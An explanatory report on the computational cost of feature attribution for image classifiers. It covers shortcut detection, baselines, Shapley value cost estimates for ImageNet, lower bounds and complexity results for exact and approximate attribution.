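# The computational cost of feature attribution across large image datasets

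## What feature attribution computes

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Each technique takes a trained model and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one particular output. For images, people usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, with the most influential areas in the brightest colours.

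An image classifier is a function that turns a picture into a list of numbers called logits, one for each class. Logits are raw scores that a final step can convert into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. The picture is also a list of numbers, each of which is a feature. Many classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input has 150,528 features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector with one entry per feature, so a complete attribution is as long as the input. Many methods instead give one score to a whole region, either a square patch or an irregular segment called a superpixel. Whatever unit receives a score is called a player, a term from game theory, and d is the number of players.

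An attribution is specific to one image and one class. A patch of reddish fur may raise the logit for "fox" and lower the logit for "cat", so *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) fixes the class before defining any scores.

### Why explain a whole dataset

One heatmap may be enough to find out why a classifier got one photograph wrong, but finding faults that nobody suspects may take more. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognised horses with excellent accuracy, but the heatmaps for certain pictures put most of the weight on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images carried a source tag. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari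 changed the prediction from car to horse. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

Test accuracy is a poor way to detect such faults. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation and test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, so a model that exploits them keeps its high score until it is used on data from another source. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, relied partly on lettering in pictures of trucks. Its accuracy on those pictures fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers inserted a logo into every image.

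People can miss a shortcut even when they closely study a handful of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and overlooked a second fault, in a neural network. They found it only by computing maps across the dataset and clustering them. For some aeroplane pictures, the network was using the artificial padding at the image border, which tended to be plain blue.

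Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, took the same approach to ImageNet, more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They clustered the attribution maps within each class and ranked the classes by how cleanly the clusters separated. In the "garbage truck" class, one cluster consisted of images that shared a watermark with high attribution. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin script at the bottom right. Developers often use ImageNet networks as the starting point for other models, which may then also rely on watermarks. *Mark My Words* (2023) warns that this possibly affects all such models.

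Clustering misses some shortcuts. Anders and colleagues checked their ranking by hand on 103 classes and found that a high rank strongly indicated a shortcut, but a low rank did not rule one out. Delzer and Bender found that the technique struggled with complex features and with datasets in which very few images lacked the shortcut. Clustering also needs an attribution for every image it searches, and this report examines the cost of computing those attributions.

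*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) separates local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over all the data. Computing a million attributions gives a million local explanations, not an importance score for the dataset. A global score might measure how much the average error rises when the model loses access to a feature. This makes sense for hospital records, where a feature such as the patient's age means the same thing in every record. It makes less sense for photographs, where a feature is a colour value at a fixed position, which may show sky in one picture and fur in the next. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the heatmaps for individual ships highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average over all of them is a bright patch in the middle of the frame.

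### Hiding and differentiating

The more direct of the two basic ways to get a score is to hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record how much the logit changes. The altered image is a masked copy, and each run of the classifier on an image or a masked copy is one model evaluation. Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods, many of them developed separately, all work by removing parts of the input. They differ in what replaces the missing part, which output they track and how they summarize the results as scores. Removing parts of the input doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes many evaluations.

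The alternative is to use derivatives. Software can differentiate the operations in a neural network, so one backward pass returns the derivative of a chosen logit with respect to all 150,528 features at once. A derivative gives the effect of a very small change in a feature, so it can disagree with the result of hiding a region, which is usually a large change. Computing derivatives also requires access to the model's internals. The maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues came from a related technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model layer by layer and takes only one forward and one backward pass per map.

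### Baselines

Hiding a region of an image means replacing its values, because a classifier built to take 150,528 numbers can't run with some of them missing. The replacement values are called the baseline.

The simplest baseline sets every pixel to zero, which is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an average colour if the pipeline first subtracts the dataset mean. Other methods replace the removed pixels with grey, a blurred version of the same picture, or content from a generative model. Blurring removes fine detail, but Covert and colleagues observe that it only partly hides large, smooth objects such as mountains. Another option is to replace the removed pixels repeatedly with pixels from other images and average the model's outputs.

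A fixed baseline takes one model evaluation per masked copy, while averaging over 50 fillings takes 50. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to one by training a surrogate model, a second network that learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs from masked copies.

The choice of replacement pixels also changes the scores, sometimes drastically. If the image shows a black cat and the baseline is black, hiding the cat's body changes almost nothing, so the body gets a score near zero however much the classifier depends on it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with tabular data, says the fixed-baseline approach takes little compute but is highly sensitive to the values chosen. Masking can also produce images unlike anything in the training set, such as a photograph with grey squares over parts of it. The logit may then fall because the masked copy is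 strange rather than because the hidden pixels mattered. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) raises this problem for medical images, where the relevant patterns are subtle and replacement pixels easily distort them.

Drawing only fillings that fit the visible part of the picture may avoid the strangeness, but it changes what the attribution measures. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over these fillings gives the same result as averaging over fillings drawn without regard to the visible features only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. No baseline is neutral in general. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline along with the attribution because maps from different baselines may not correlate, and this advice applies well to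 images too.

### The value function and the Shapley value

Once the image x, the class y and the baseline are fixed, every set of visible players has a definite value. Write N for the set of all d players, S for the players left visible, and x_S for the masked copy that keeps S and fills the rest from the baseline. The value function is

$$v(S) = [f(x_S)]_y ,$$

the logit for class y when the classifier receives x_S. The class stays the same throughout, even if some masked copies would get a different label. With an averaged baseline, v(S) is the mean of the logit over the fillings.

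The obvious score for player i is v(N) − v(N without i), the drop in the logit when i alone is hidden. Computing it for every player in an image takes only d + 1 evaluations. However, it understates the importance of redundant features. If a truck and a watermark are each enough for a confident prediction, the logit stays high when either one is hidden, so both scores are low.

The Shapley value deals with this by measuring each player's contribution in every possible company. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. For player i it is

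$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr) .$$

The bracketed term on the right is the change in the logit when i is added to the visible players in S. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of size |S| that exclude i, so the formula averages this change over all sets of each size, then over the d possible sizes, from 0 to d − 1. Equivalently, the players can be revealed one at a time, starting from the baseline. The Shapley value of i is then the change in the logit when i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

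Its appeal rests on four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the logit for the full image and the logit for the baseline alone.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a player that never changes the logit gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The attribution for two networks whose logits are added together is thus the sum of their separate attributions.

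No other scoring rule has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 paper on SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, started from a somewhat different list and claimed that symmetry followed from one of the other conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, showing that symmetry has to be assumed separately.

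The properties guarantee a consistent division of v(N) − v(∅). They cannot repair a bad baseline, because the baseline is already inside v.

### A three-player example

Take a photograph of a garbage truck and divide it into three regions: the truck, a watermark and the street. Each region is either visible or hidden, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 masked copies, counting the untouched image and the bare baseline. Suppose the classifier returns these (invented) logits for "garbage truck":

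| Visible regions | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| truck | 8 |
| watermark | 6 |
| street | 2 |
| truck and watermark | 9 |
| truck and street | 9 |
| watermark and street | 6 |
| all three | 10 |

The watermark alone raises the logit from 2 to 6, so the classifier has learned to use it. But hiding only the watermark lowers the logit from 10 to 9, and so does hiding only the street. A search for shortcuts that relied on this drop would therefore rank the watermark and the street equally.

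For the Shapley values, reveal the regions in each of the six possible orders and read off what each one adds:

| Order of appearance | Truck adds | Watermark adds | Street adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck, watermark, street | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| truck, street, watermark | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| watermark, truck, street | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| watermark, street, truck | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| street, truck, watermark | 7 | 1 | 0 |
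| street, watermark, truck | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, for instance, adding the truck raises the logit from 2 to 8, adding the watermark raises it to 9 and adding the street raises it to 10. Every row adds up to 8, the gap between the full image and the baseline, and so do the averages, as efficiency requires. The watermark now scores five times as much as the street. Applying the formula directly to the subsets gives the same answer. With three players, it weights the empty set by 1/3, each set of one by 1/6 and the set of two by 1/3, so the watermark's score is 4/3 + 1/6 + 4/6 + 1/3 = 2.5.

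The six orders needed only the eight model evaluations in the first table, one for each subset of the three regions. If the street is split into road and sky, every masked copy of the three regions other than the sky occurs twice, once with the sky visible and once with it hidden, so the eight evaluations become sixteen. Van Batenburg's own illustration, a black-and-white picture cut into quarters, also needs sixteen. Each additional player doubles the number, so d players need 2^d evaluations per image, which is 1,024 for ten players and 1,048,576 for twenty. With all 150,528 features as players, the number of masked copies has more than 45,000 digits. Practical methods therefore estimate Shapley values from a small sample of the masked copies.

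## Counting the cost before starting

Even a small sample of masked copies per image adds up to a long job when there are more than a million images. The total time is a product of five factors, so a person can estimate it on paper before running anything:

$$T = n \times k \times m \times b \times t .$$

Here n is the number of images, k the number of outputs to explain per image, m the number of model evaluations per explanation, b the number of baseline samples per evaluation, and t the time one evaluation takes.

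### The five factors

The time grows in direct proportion to n as long as the method processes each image separately. The number of outputs, k, is 1 when only the predicted class matters. When attributions are needed for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, k depends on the method. A backward pass returns the derivative of one logit, so each additional class needs another backward pass. With masking, k can stay at 1 because one run of the classifier on a masked copy returns the logits for every class, and the same evaluations can be used to compute all the attributions.

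Methods differ most in m. Hiding each of the d players once takes d + 1 evaluations, as does revealing them one at a time in a single random order. Averaging over several orders gives a better estimate of the Shapley values. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the total for r random orders as rd + 1 evaluations, since they all start from the same baseline, with every player hidden. Computing exact Shapley values takes 2^d evaluations. The number of backward passes, for methods that use them, does not depend on d.

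The fourth factor, b, is 1 for a fixed baseline and otherwise the number of fillings. The last factor, t, depends on the classifier, the hardware and how many images the hardware processes together. The product leaves out the time for loading images, building masked copies and turning logits into scores. This is usually a fair simplification. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that model evaluations typically take much longer than the regression that some estimators solve afterwards.

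Larger images increase both m and t. Doubling the side of an image from 224 to 448 pixels quadruples the number of features to 602,112. It also roughly quadruples the work of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. A method that scores every feature by hiding it therefore takes about sixteen times as long. The increase can be greater for a transformer, because its attention layers compare every patch with every other patch. Dividing the larger image into the same number of regions keeps m constant, so only t grows. If the regions stay the same size in pixels, their number quadruples and the method again takes about sixteen times as long on a convolutional network.

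### ImageNet at 1,000 evaluations a second

The ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images. This section assumes hardware that sustains 1,000 model evaluations a second at 224 × 224 pixels, one class to explain per image, and a fixed baseline. It also assumes that a backward pass takes as much compute as two evaluations, so a forward and a backward pass together count as three. Where the table uses 196 regions, they are squares of 16 × 16 pixels in a 14 × 14 grid.

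| Computation | Evaluations per image | Total evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 1 | 1.28 million | 21 minutes |
| One forward and one backward pass | 3 | 3.84 million | 64 minutes |
| One random order of 196 regions | 197 | 252 million | 2.9 days |
| 2,440 masked copies, 196 regions | 2,440 | 3.13 billion | 36 days |
| Exact Shapley values, 16 regions | 65,536 | 84.0 billion | 2.7 years |
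| One random order of all features | 150,529 | 193 billion | 6.1 years |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 regions | 1,048,576 | 1.34 trillion | 43 years |

The rows with d + 1 evaluations also apply to hiding each player once. Kernel SHAP is a popular estimator of Shapley values, and the SHAP library's version runs 2d + 2,048 masked copies by default, or 2,440 for 196 players.

Methods that take the same amount of computation can differ in quality. In the garbage-truck example, a single random order gives the watermark a score of 1 or 4, never its Shapley value of 2.5, so the estimate in the three-day row is very rough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 12 random orders to produce the quick, noisy explanations on which they trained a faster method. With 196 regions, 12 orders take 2,353 evaluations per image, or 35 days for ImageNet, almost the same as the Kernel SHAP default.

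Changing an assumption rescales the table. Averaging over 50 fillings turns the 36 days into five years. A classifier that manages only 250 evaluations a second makes every entry four times as long. Eight identical devices can process different images in parallel, which divides every entry by eight and cuts the 36 days to four and a half. The device-hours, and hence the bill, stay the same. Every entry is proportional to t, so t is worth measuring. At the assumed rate, timing 10,000 masked copies takes ten seconds.

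Explaining all 1,000 classes nearly eliminates the derivative method's speed advantage of about 800 to 1. Running the 2,440 masked copies still takes 36 days, apart from the extra arithmetic of turning logits into scores. The derivative method needs one forward pass and 1,000 backward passes per image, which count as 2,001 evaluations, so its running time rises from 64 minutes to almost 30 days.

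### Storing the results

With one score per feature, at 32 bits or four bytes each, the attributions for one class come to

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 150{,}528 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 771 \text{ GB}.$$

Storing an attribution for every colour value in every image takes 771 GB for one class, four times as much as the uncompressed images at one byte per colour value. Storing attributions for 196 regions per image instead takes about 1 GB. For all 1,000 classes, the totals are 771 TB and about 1 TB.

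A heatmap usually shows only the sum of each pixel's three colour scores, and storing just that sum cuts storage from 771 GB to 257 GB. Using 16-bit numbers would halve either figure but lose some precision.

Storage can also slow down a method that needs little computation. To finish the derivative run in 64 minutes while saving a score for every feature, the disk must sustain a write speed of about 200 MB per second. A method that takes 36 days to produce 1 GB does not need a fast disk.

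### Why exact Shapley values need every subset

The 2^d in the table is a minimum for any method that sees only the model's outputs. To prove this, it helps to write the Shapley value in the form that Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, use, where the change from adding player i to the set S has the weight

$$\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} .$$

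This equals the weight in the earlier formula and is positive for every S. Each subset T appears exactly once in player i's score, and the coefficient of v(T) is never zero. It is positive if T contains i, because v(T) is then the value after i joins, and negative otherwise, because v(T) is then the value before i joins.

A method that evaluates every subset except one, T, cannot guarantee exact scores. Two models can give the same logits on all the other masked copies but different logits on T. The method would return the same scores for both models, but their true scores differ because v(T) has a non-zero coefficient in each score. The method is therefore wrong about at least one of the models. Choosing each subset based on earlier results does not help, because those results are also the same for both models. Computing only one player's score does not help either, because that score alone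 depends on all 2^d subsets.

In the garbage truck example, suppose somebody skips the masked copy that shows the truck and the street, and uses a logit of 12 instead of the actual 9. The watermark's score would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, the truck's would rise from 5 to 5.5, and the street's would rise from 0.5 to 1. The scores would still add up to 8, so checking efficiency would not reveal the mistake.

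The argument holds only if the masked copies are all different. If a region of the photograph already matches the baseline, hiding it changes nothing, and pairs of subsets share one evaluation. The argument also assumes nothing about the model's structure. A method that could rely on some structure might be able to infer the missing logit.

The proof applies only to exact scores. With 196 regions, a subset that shows half of them has a coefficient of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ in each score, so changing its logit by 10 would move the scores by far less than a computer's rounding error. Subsets with only one visible region or only one hidden region matter much more, because each has a coefficient of 1/196 in that region's score. A method that accepts a small error can therefore skip nearly all subsets. Musco and Witter proved that a modified Kernel SHAP achieves a guaranteed accuracy with on the order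 of d log d evaluations.

### Why even a linear model needs about d evaluations

Estimates have a minimum cost as well, and the simplest possible model is enough to show it. In a linear model each player adds a fixed amount to the output whatever the company, so that

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i ,$$

and the Shapley value of player i is simply a_i. With a fixed baseline, the copy that hides everything is the same for all images, so one evaluation supplies v(∅) for the whole dataset. Every other evaluation gives one equation: the a_i of the visible players add up to v(S) − v(∅). There are d unknowns. Fewer than d equations have infinitely many solutions, if they have any, and in these solutions at least one player's score can take any value. No choice of subsets avoids this. Hiding the players one at a time does reach the minimum.

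Scoring every feature of ImageNet therefore takes six years, even with a linear classifier, if the method uses only the classifier's outputs and reuses nothing between images. A method that handles nonlinear networks must also handle linear ones, so it is no faster. Allowing some error reduces the time only a little. Musco and Witter point out that the best sampling schemes for fitting a linear model to data still need a number of samples proportional to d, and more as the permitted error shrinks.

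Each way around the bound relies on an assumption that is not in the proof, such as sparsity. If only s of the d players have nonzero scores, compressed sensing, which recovers signals with few nonzero entries from few measurements, reduces the number of evaluations to the order of s log(d/s). With 100 relevant features out of 150,528, that expression is about 730, although the constant in front of it may be several times larger than one. The saving depends on the scores being sparse, which is not guaranteed for a photograph.

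Derivatives are a more dependable way to reduce the computation. One backward pass through a linear model returns all its weights, and multiplying each weight by the difference between the feature and its baseline value gives a_i. This takes as much computing as three evaluations, instead of 150,528, which accounts for the gap between an hour and six years in the table. For a nonlinear network, however, the derivative no longer gives the Shapley value.

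Grouping pixels into regions lowers d. Methods can also share information between images. A linear model has the same weights for every image, so a method that worked them out on one image could explain all the others without evaluating the model again. Deep networks are not that simple, but their behaviour on one image still gives some information about their behaviour on the next, and Musco and Witter mention methods that use it.

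### When the model's internals are available

In principle, a person who has the classifier's weights can work out the logit for any masked copy without running the classifier. The two bounds then no longer apply, and the question becomes how much computation the Shapley values require.

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how much computation they require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size d, such as d² or d³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Most researchers believe that P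 ≠ NP, and if they are right, no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the visible features. It proves that when the features are statistically independent, computing all the Shapley values is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's expected output.

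Half of the proof is short. By efficiency, the scores add up to the model's output on the image minus its expected output, so anyone who has the scores can read off the expectation. The other half shows how to get from expectations to scores without visiting all the subsets. Shapley weights depend only on the size of a subset, so it is enough to know V_j, the total of the expected outputs over all subsets of size j. To find these totals for features with two possible values, set player i aside and make the remaining d − 1 features more likely to take the values they have in the image. Specifically, replace each probability p of the image's value by (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. The expected output E_z under the new probabilities then satisfies

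$$\sum_{j=0}^{d-1} z^j V_j = (1+z)^{d-1} E_z .$$

Doing this for d different values of z gives d linear equations for the d totals, which have exactly one solution. The calculation runs once with player i held at its value in the image and once with it held at the alternative, so a sum over exponentially many subsets becomes a sum over about 2d expectations.

Whether Shapley values are easy to compute depends on whether the expectation is. For linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees, the expectation is easy, so Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. For logistic regression, the problem is #P-hard even when every input is equally likely. It is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations, because each of their neurons is a logistic regression.

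The choice of output discussed in the previous section affects the result for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues take the model's output to be a probability. The logit of the same model is a linear function, whose Shapley values follow from a simple formula, so explaining the logit makes a #P-hard problem trivial. A deep network benefits much less from switching to the logit because it has nonlinear steps in every layer, not only at the end.

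Shapley values are harder to compute without the assumption that features are independent. If the distribution is the training data, computing the model's expected output takes one pass over the dataset, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley values is #P-hard even for models that return one of their input features unchanged. The difficulty comes from the value function, which has to condition on every possible combination of visible features.

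#### Fixed baselines

Much practical software replaces hidden features with baseline values without conditioning on the visible ones, and the complexity of computing Shapley values depends on which definition is used. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the variants model by model. For a decision tree with the training data as the distribution, computing the conditional version is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). With a fixed baseline, or with replacement values drawn independently of the visible features, the computation for the same tree takes polynomial time.

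Marzouk and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm computes fixed-baseline Shapley values for all sigmoid networks unless P = NP. Their proof uses weighted voting, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota. A player is a dummy if its votes never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and determining whether a given player is a dummy is known to be hard. A small sigmoid network can simulate the vote, with each visible feature representing a player who has joined the coalition. The player is a dummy exactly when its Shapley value in the network is below a certain threshold, so a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values would also give a fast way to detect dummies.

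How hard a model is to explain can depend as much on how it combines its parts as on the parts themselves. An ensemble of decision trees is easy to explain if it averages the trees' outputs, but the fixed-baseline problem is NP-hard if the trees choose a class by majority vote.

#### Structures that make the problem easy

Arenas and colleagues studied which models with true-or-false inputs and a yes-or-no output allow attributions to be computed in polynomial time. Their algorithm does this for logical circuits that meet two conditions, provided the features are independent. The inputs to each AND gate must depend on separate features, and no two inputs to an OR gate may be true at the same time. Decision trees over binary features are a special case of these circuits. If either condition is dropped, the problem is #P-hard.

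Formulas in disjunctive normal form are one class of models that lacks the condition on OR gates. Such a formula is true if at least one of a list of AND-combinations holds. Arenas and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method comes within a chosen percentage of the correct score for these formulas with high probability. They also ruled out an efficient way of deciding which of two features has the higher score.

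This does not conflict with the guarantees for sampling, because it concerns percentage error and they concern absolute error. A small percentage error is hard to achieve when a score is very close to zero, since the method has to distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from zero. An absolute error, such as 0.01 of a probability, is much easier to achieve, because the number of random orders needed for one player depends on the permitted error and not on d. Absolute error is the relevant kind for a heatmap, where a tiny score and a zero look alike, though rankings of regions with nearly equal scores deserve less trust.

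*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) identifies width as the main obstacle to computing Shapley values for neural networks, at least in a restricted family. A tensor network represents a huge table of numbers as many small, linked tables. Computing Shapley values for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, but if the small tables form a single chain, called a tensor train, the computation takes polynomial time and splits well across parallel processors.

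The same paper translates binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, into such chains. The translation takes time proportional to R^W multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where W is the network's width and R measures how many of a neuron's inputs must be active before it switches on. A deep network is therefore manageable if it is narrow, but limiting the depth does not help, because the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Image classifiers are too wide for this approach. Even with R at 2 and a width of 64, which is tiny for an image model, R^W is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

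### Worst cases and real networks

These hardness results leave open how slow the best algorithm must be. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√d, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of d. With d = 196 players, 2^√d is 16,384, whereas 2^d is about 10⁵⁹.

Computer scientists used to close this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying logical formulas with three variables per clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026; The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* covers both companies' announcements. OpenAI's proof passed a check in the proof language Lean. The checked version gives a slightly weaker time bound than the written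 paper, but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions of such formulas in less than exponential time, though not in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

The refutation removes a reason for believing that computing exact Shapley values for an open model must take exponential time. It does not by itself speed up the computation. The hardness proofs translate counting problems into Shapley problems, and a faster way to count would help only with an equally compact translation in the other direction. The bound of 2^d evaluations for a closed model still holds, because its proof does not rely on any hypothesis about computing time.

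A worst-case result describes the hardest networks in a class, and trained networks may be easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) computed exact Shapley values for a convolutional network trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. They divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid and used a zero baseline. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, finished in 34 seconds on one graphics processor, whereas evaluating all 2^64 masked copies of the image at 1,000 a second would take about 585 million years.

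The algorithm handles masked copies in groups. It starts with all subsets in one group and uses the network's weights to calculate a lower and an upper limit on the output that hold for every masked copy in the group. If the limits are far apart, it picks a region, splits the group into subsets that show the region and subsets that hide it, and calculates tighter limits for each half. Once a group's limits are equal, every subset in it has the same value and needs no further work. For the digit network, this happened early for very large groups. After 25 seconds, before the algorithm had finished, the limits already showed which regions mattered. On a linear model, the algorithm finishes in its first step.

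It is hard to predict when VeriSHAP will succeed. Boetius and colleagues tested it on small networks with tabular data. Plain enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP up to about 2^20 subsets but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 2^25 subsets in a little over five minutes, and it found reasonably tight bounds for one dataset with 60 features (2^60 subsets). However, it failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer features. On the same data, VeriSHAP took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear activations and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh activations.

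The digit network is far smaller than an ImageNet classifier, and the 34 seconds covered one class on one image. Even if every ImageNet image took only that long, computing exact attributions for the training set would take the processor 504 days.

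## Deciding how many images to explain

The totals so far are for explaining all 1,281,167 images, which is often unnecessary. Several hundred images can be enough to estimate how much a classifier relies on backgrounds on average, while finding a fault that affects one image in a thousand may take 30,000. A few uses need the whole dataset. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) produced more than a million heatmap masks to train new classifiers to rely on the object and not its surroundings.

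### Averages need few images

Suppose the goal is to estimate one player's average score over the dataset, and the true score varies from image to image with variance σ². The average over n randomly chosen images has a standard error, or typical distance from the dataset's average, of σ/√n. Quadrupling the number of images halves this error. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a dataset of a million images needs no larger sample than one of fifty thousand.

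In practice the scores are estimates, which adds noise. Assume that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated runs, and that a single run has noise variance τ². With r runs on each image, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{r}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{nr} .$$

The computing budget fixes the total number of runs, nr. Dividing those runs among more images shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best plan is to explain as many images as possible with one run each.

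Suppose there are 196 regions, σ equals τ, and the target standard error is 5% of σ. With one random order per image, this takes 800 images and 157,600 evaluations, or less than three minutes at 1,000 evaluations a second. With 12 random orders per image, it takes only 434 images, but over a million evaluations and 17 minutes. The individual maps from the shorter run would be too noisy to present, but their average is as precise as the average from the longer run.

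Averaging over more images does not remove bias. If every estimate is 0.3 too high, so is the mean. Averaging also fails to remove the effect of noise if it uses absolute values, which is a common way to turn SHAP scores into a global ranking. Suppose a region has a true score of 0 and its estimates are +1 or −1 equally often. Their mean is close to 0, but their mean absolute value is exactly 1, however many images are used. These rankings therefore need fairly accurate scores for each image.

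### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, designed a method called SAGE that estimates a dataset-wide score directly. It divides up the model's accuracy over the whole dataset instead of one logit for one image. The value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr] ,$$

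where ℓ is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), Y is the correct label, f_S(X_S) is the prediction averaged over fillings for the hidden features, and f_∅ is the average prediction when everything is hidden. The expectations run over the labelled images. So v(S) is the amount by which the loss falls when the model can see the features in S, and a feature's SAGE score is its Shapley value in this game.

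Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's SAGE score is also the average of its Shapley values for the loss on each image. SAGE estimates this average without first explaining each image accurately. At each step it draws a random image and a random feature order, reveals the features one at a time, and adds each drop in the loss to the running average for that feature. With m fillings per masked copy, n steps take n × d × m evaluations. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, so the program can estimate its error as it runs. Covert and colleagues stop it when the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

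In their experiments, averaging fully converged explanations of single images took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations to reach the same scores. They acknowledge that a looser convergence standard for the single explanations would narrow the gap. The formula above predicts this, because the wasted evaluations go into making each image's explanation more precise than necessary.

SAGE is still slow when it treats every pixel as a separate feature. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and 128 fillings, one step takes 100,352 evaluations. At 1,000 evaluations a second, a step with the same number of fillings would take more than five hours for all 150,528 features of an ImageNet image, but 25 seconds for 196 regions. Using fewer fillings makes each step faster, but because the loss of an average prediction differs from the average of the losses, it can bias the scores in a way that adding images does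 not correct.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit features the model never uses because they are correlated with important ones. This is true of SAGE as defined, which replaces hidden features with values that fit the visible ones. The program that Covert and colleagues ran draws those values without regard to the visible features, so an unused feature has a true score of zero, but many masked copies look like no real image. A high score is also a weak reason to keep a feature when building a smaller model. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley properties do not guarantee a good selection.

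### Pixel positions do not line up

SAGE also scores fixed positions, which show different things in different photographs. Digits in MNIST are centered, so a pixel's position has some meaning, and SAGE's high scores for the central region make sense. Even on MNIST, the total score of a set of pixels had a correlation of only 0.49 with the performance of models retrained on that set. For a bank-marketing dataset with 16 named columns, the correlation was 0.99. Redundancy among the pixels probably explains part of the difference.

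Averaging heatmaps by position works when the shortcut appears in the same place in each image. The average heatmap that Lapuschkin and colleagues computed for "horse" was bright in the lower left corner, where the source tag appeared. Their average for "boat" was bright along the bottom, where the same classifier relied on water. Averaging takes almost no extra computing once the heatmaps exist, so it is worth trying. But if a watermark appeared in a different corner each time, the average would show only a faint smudge in each corner.

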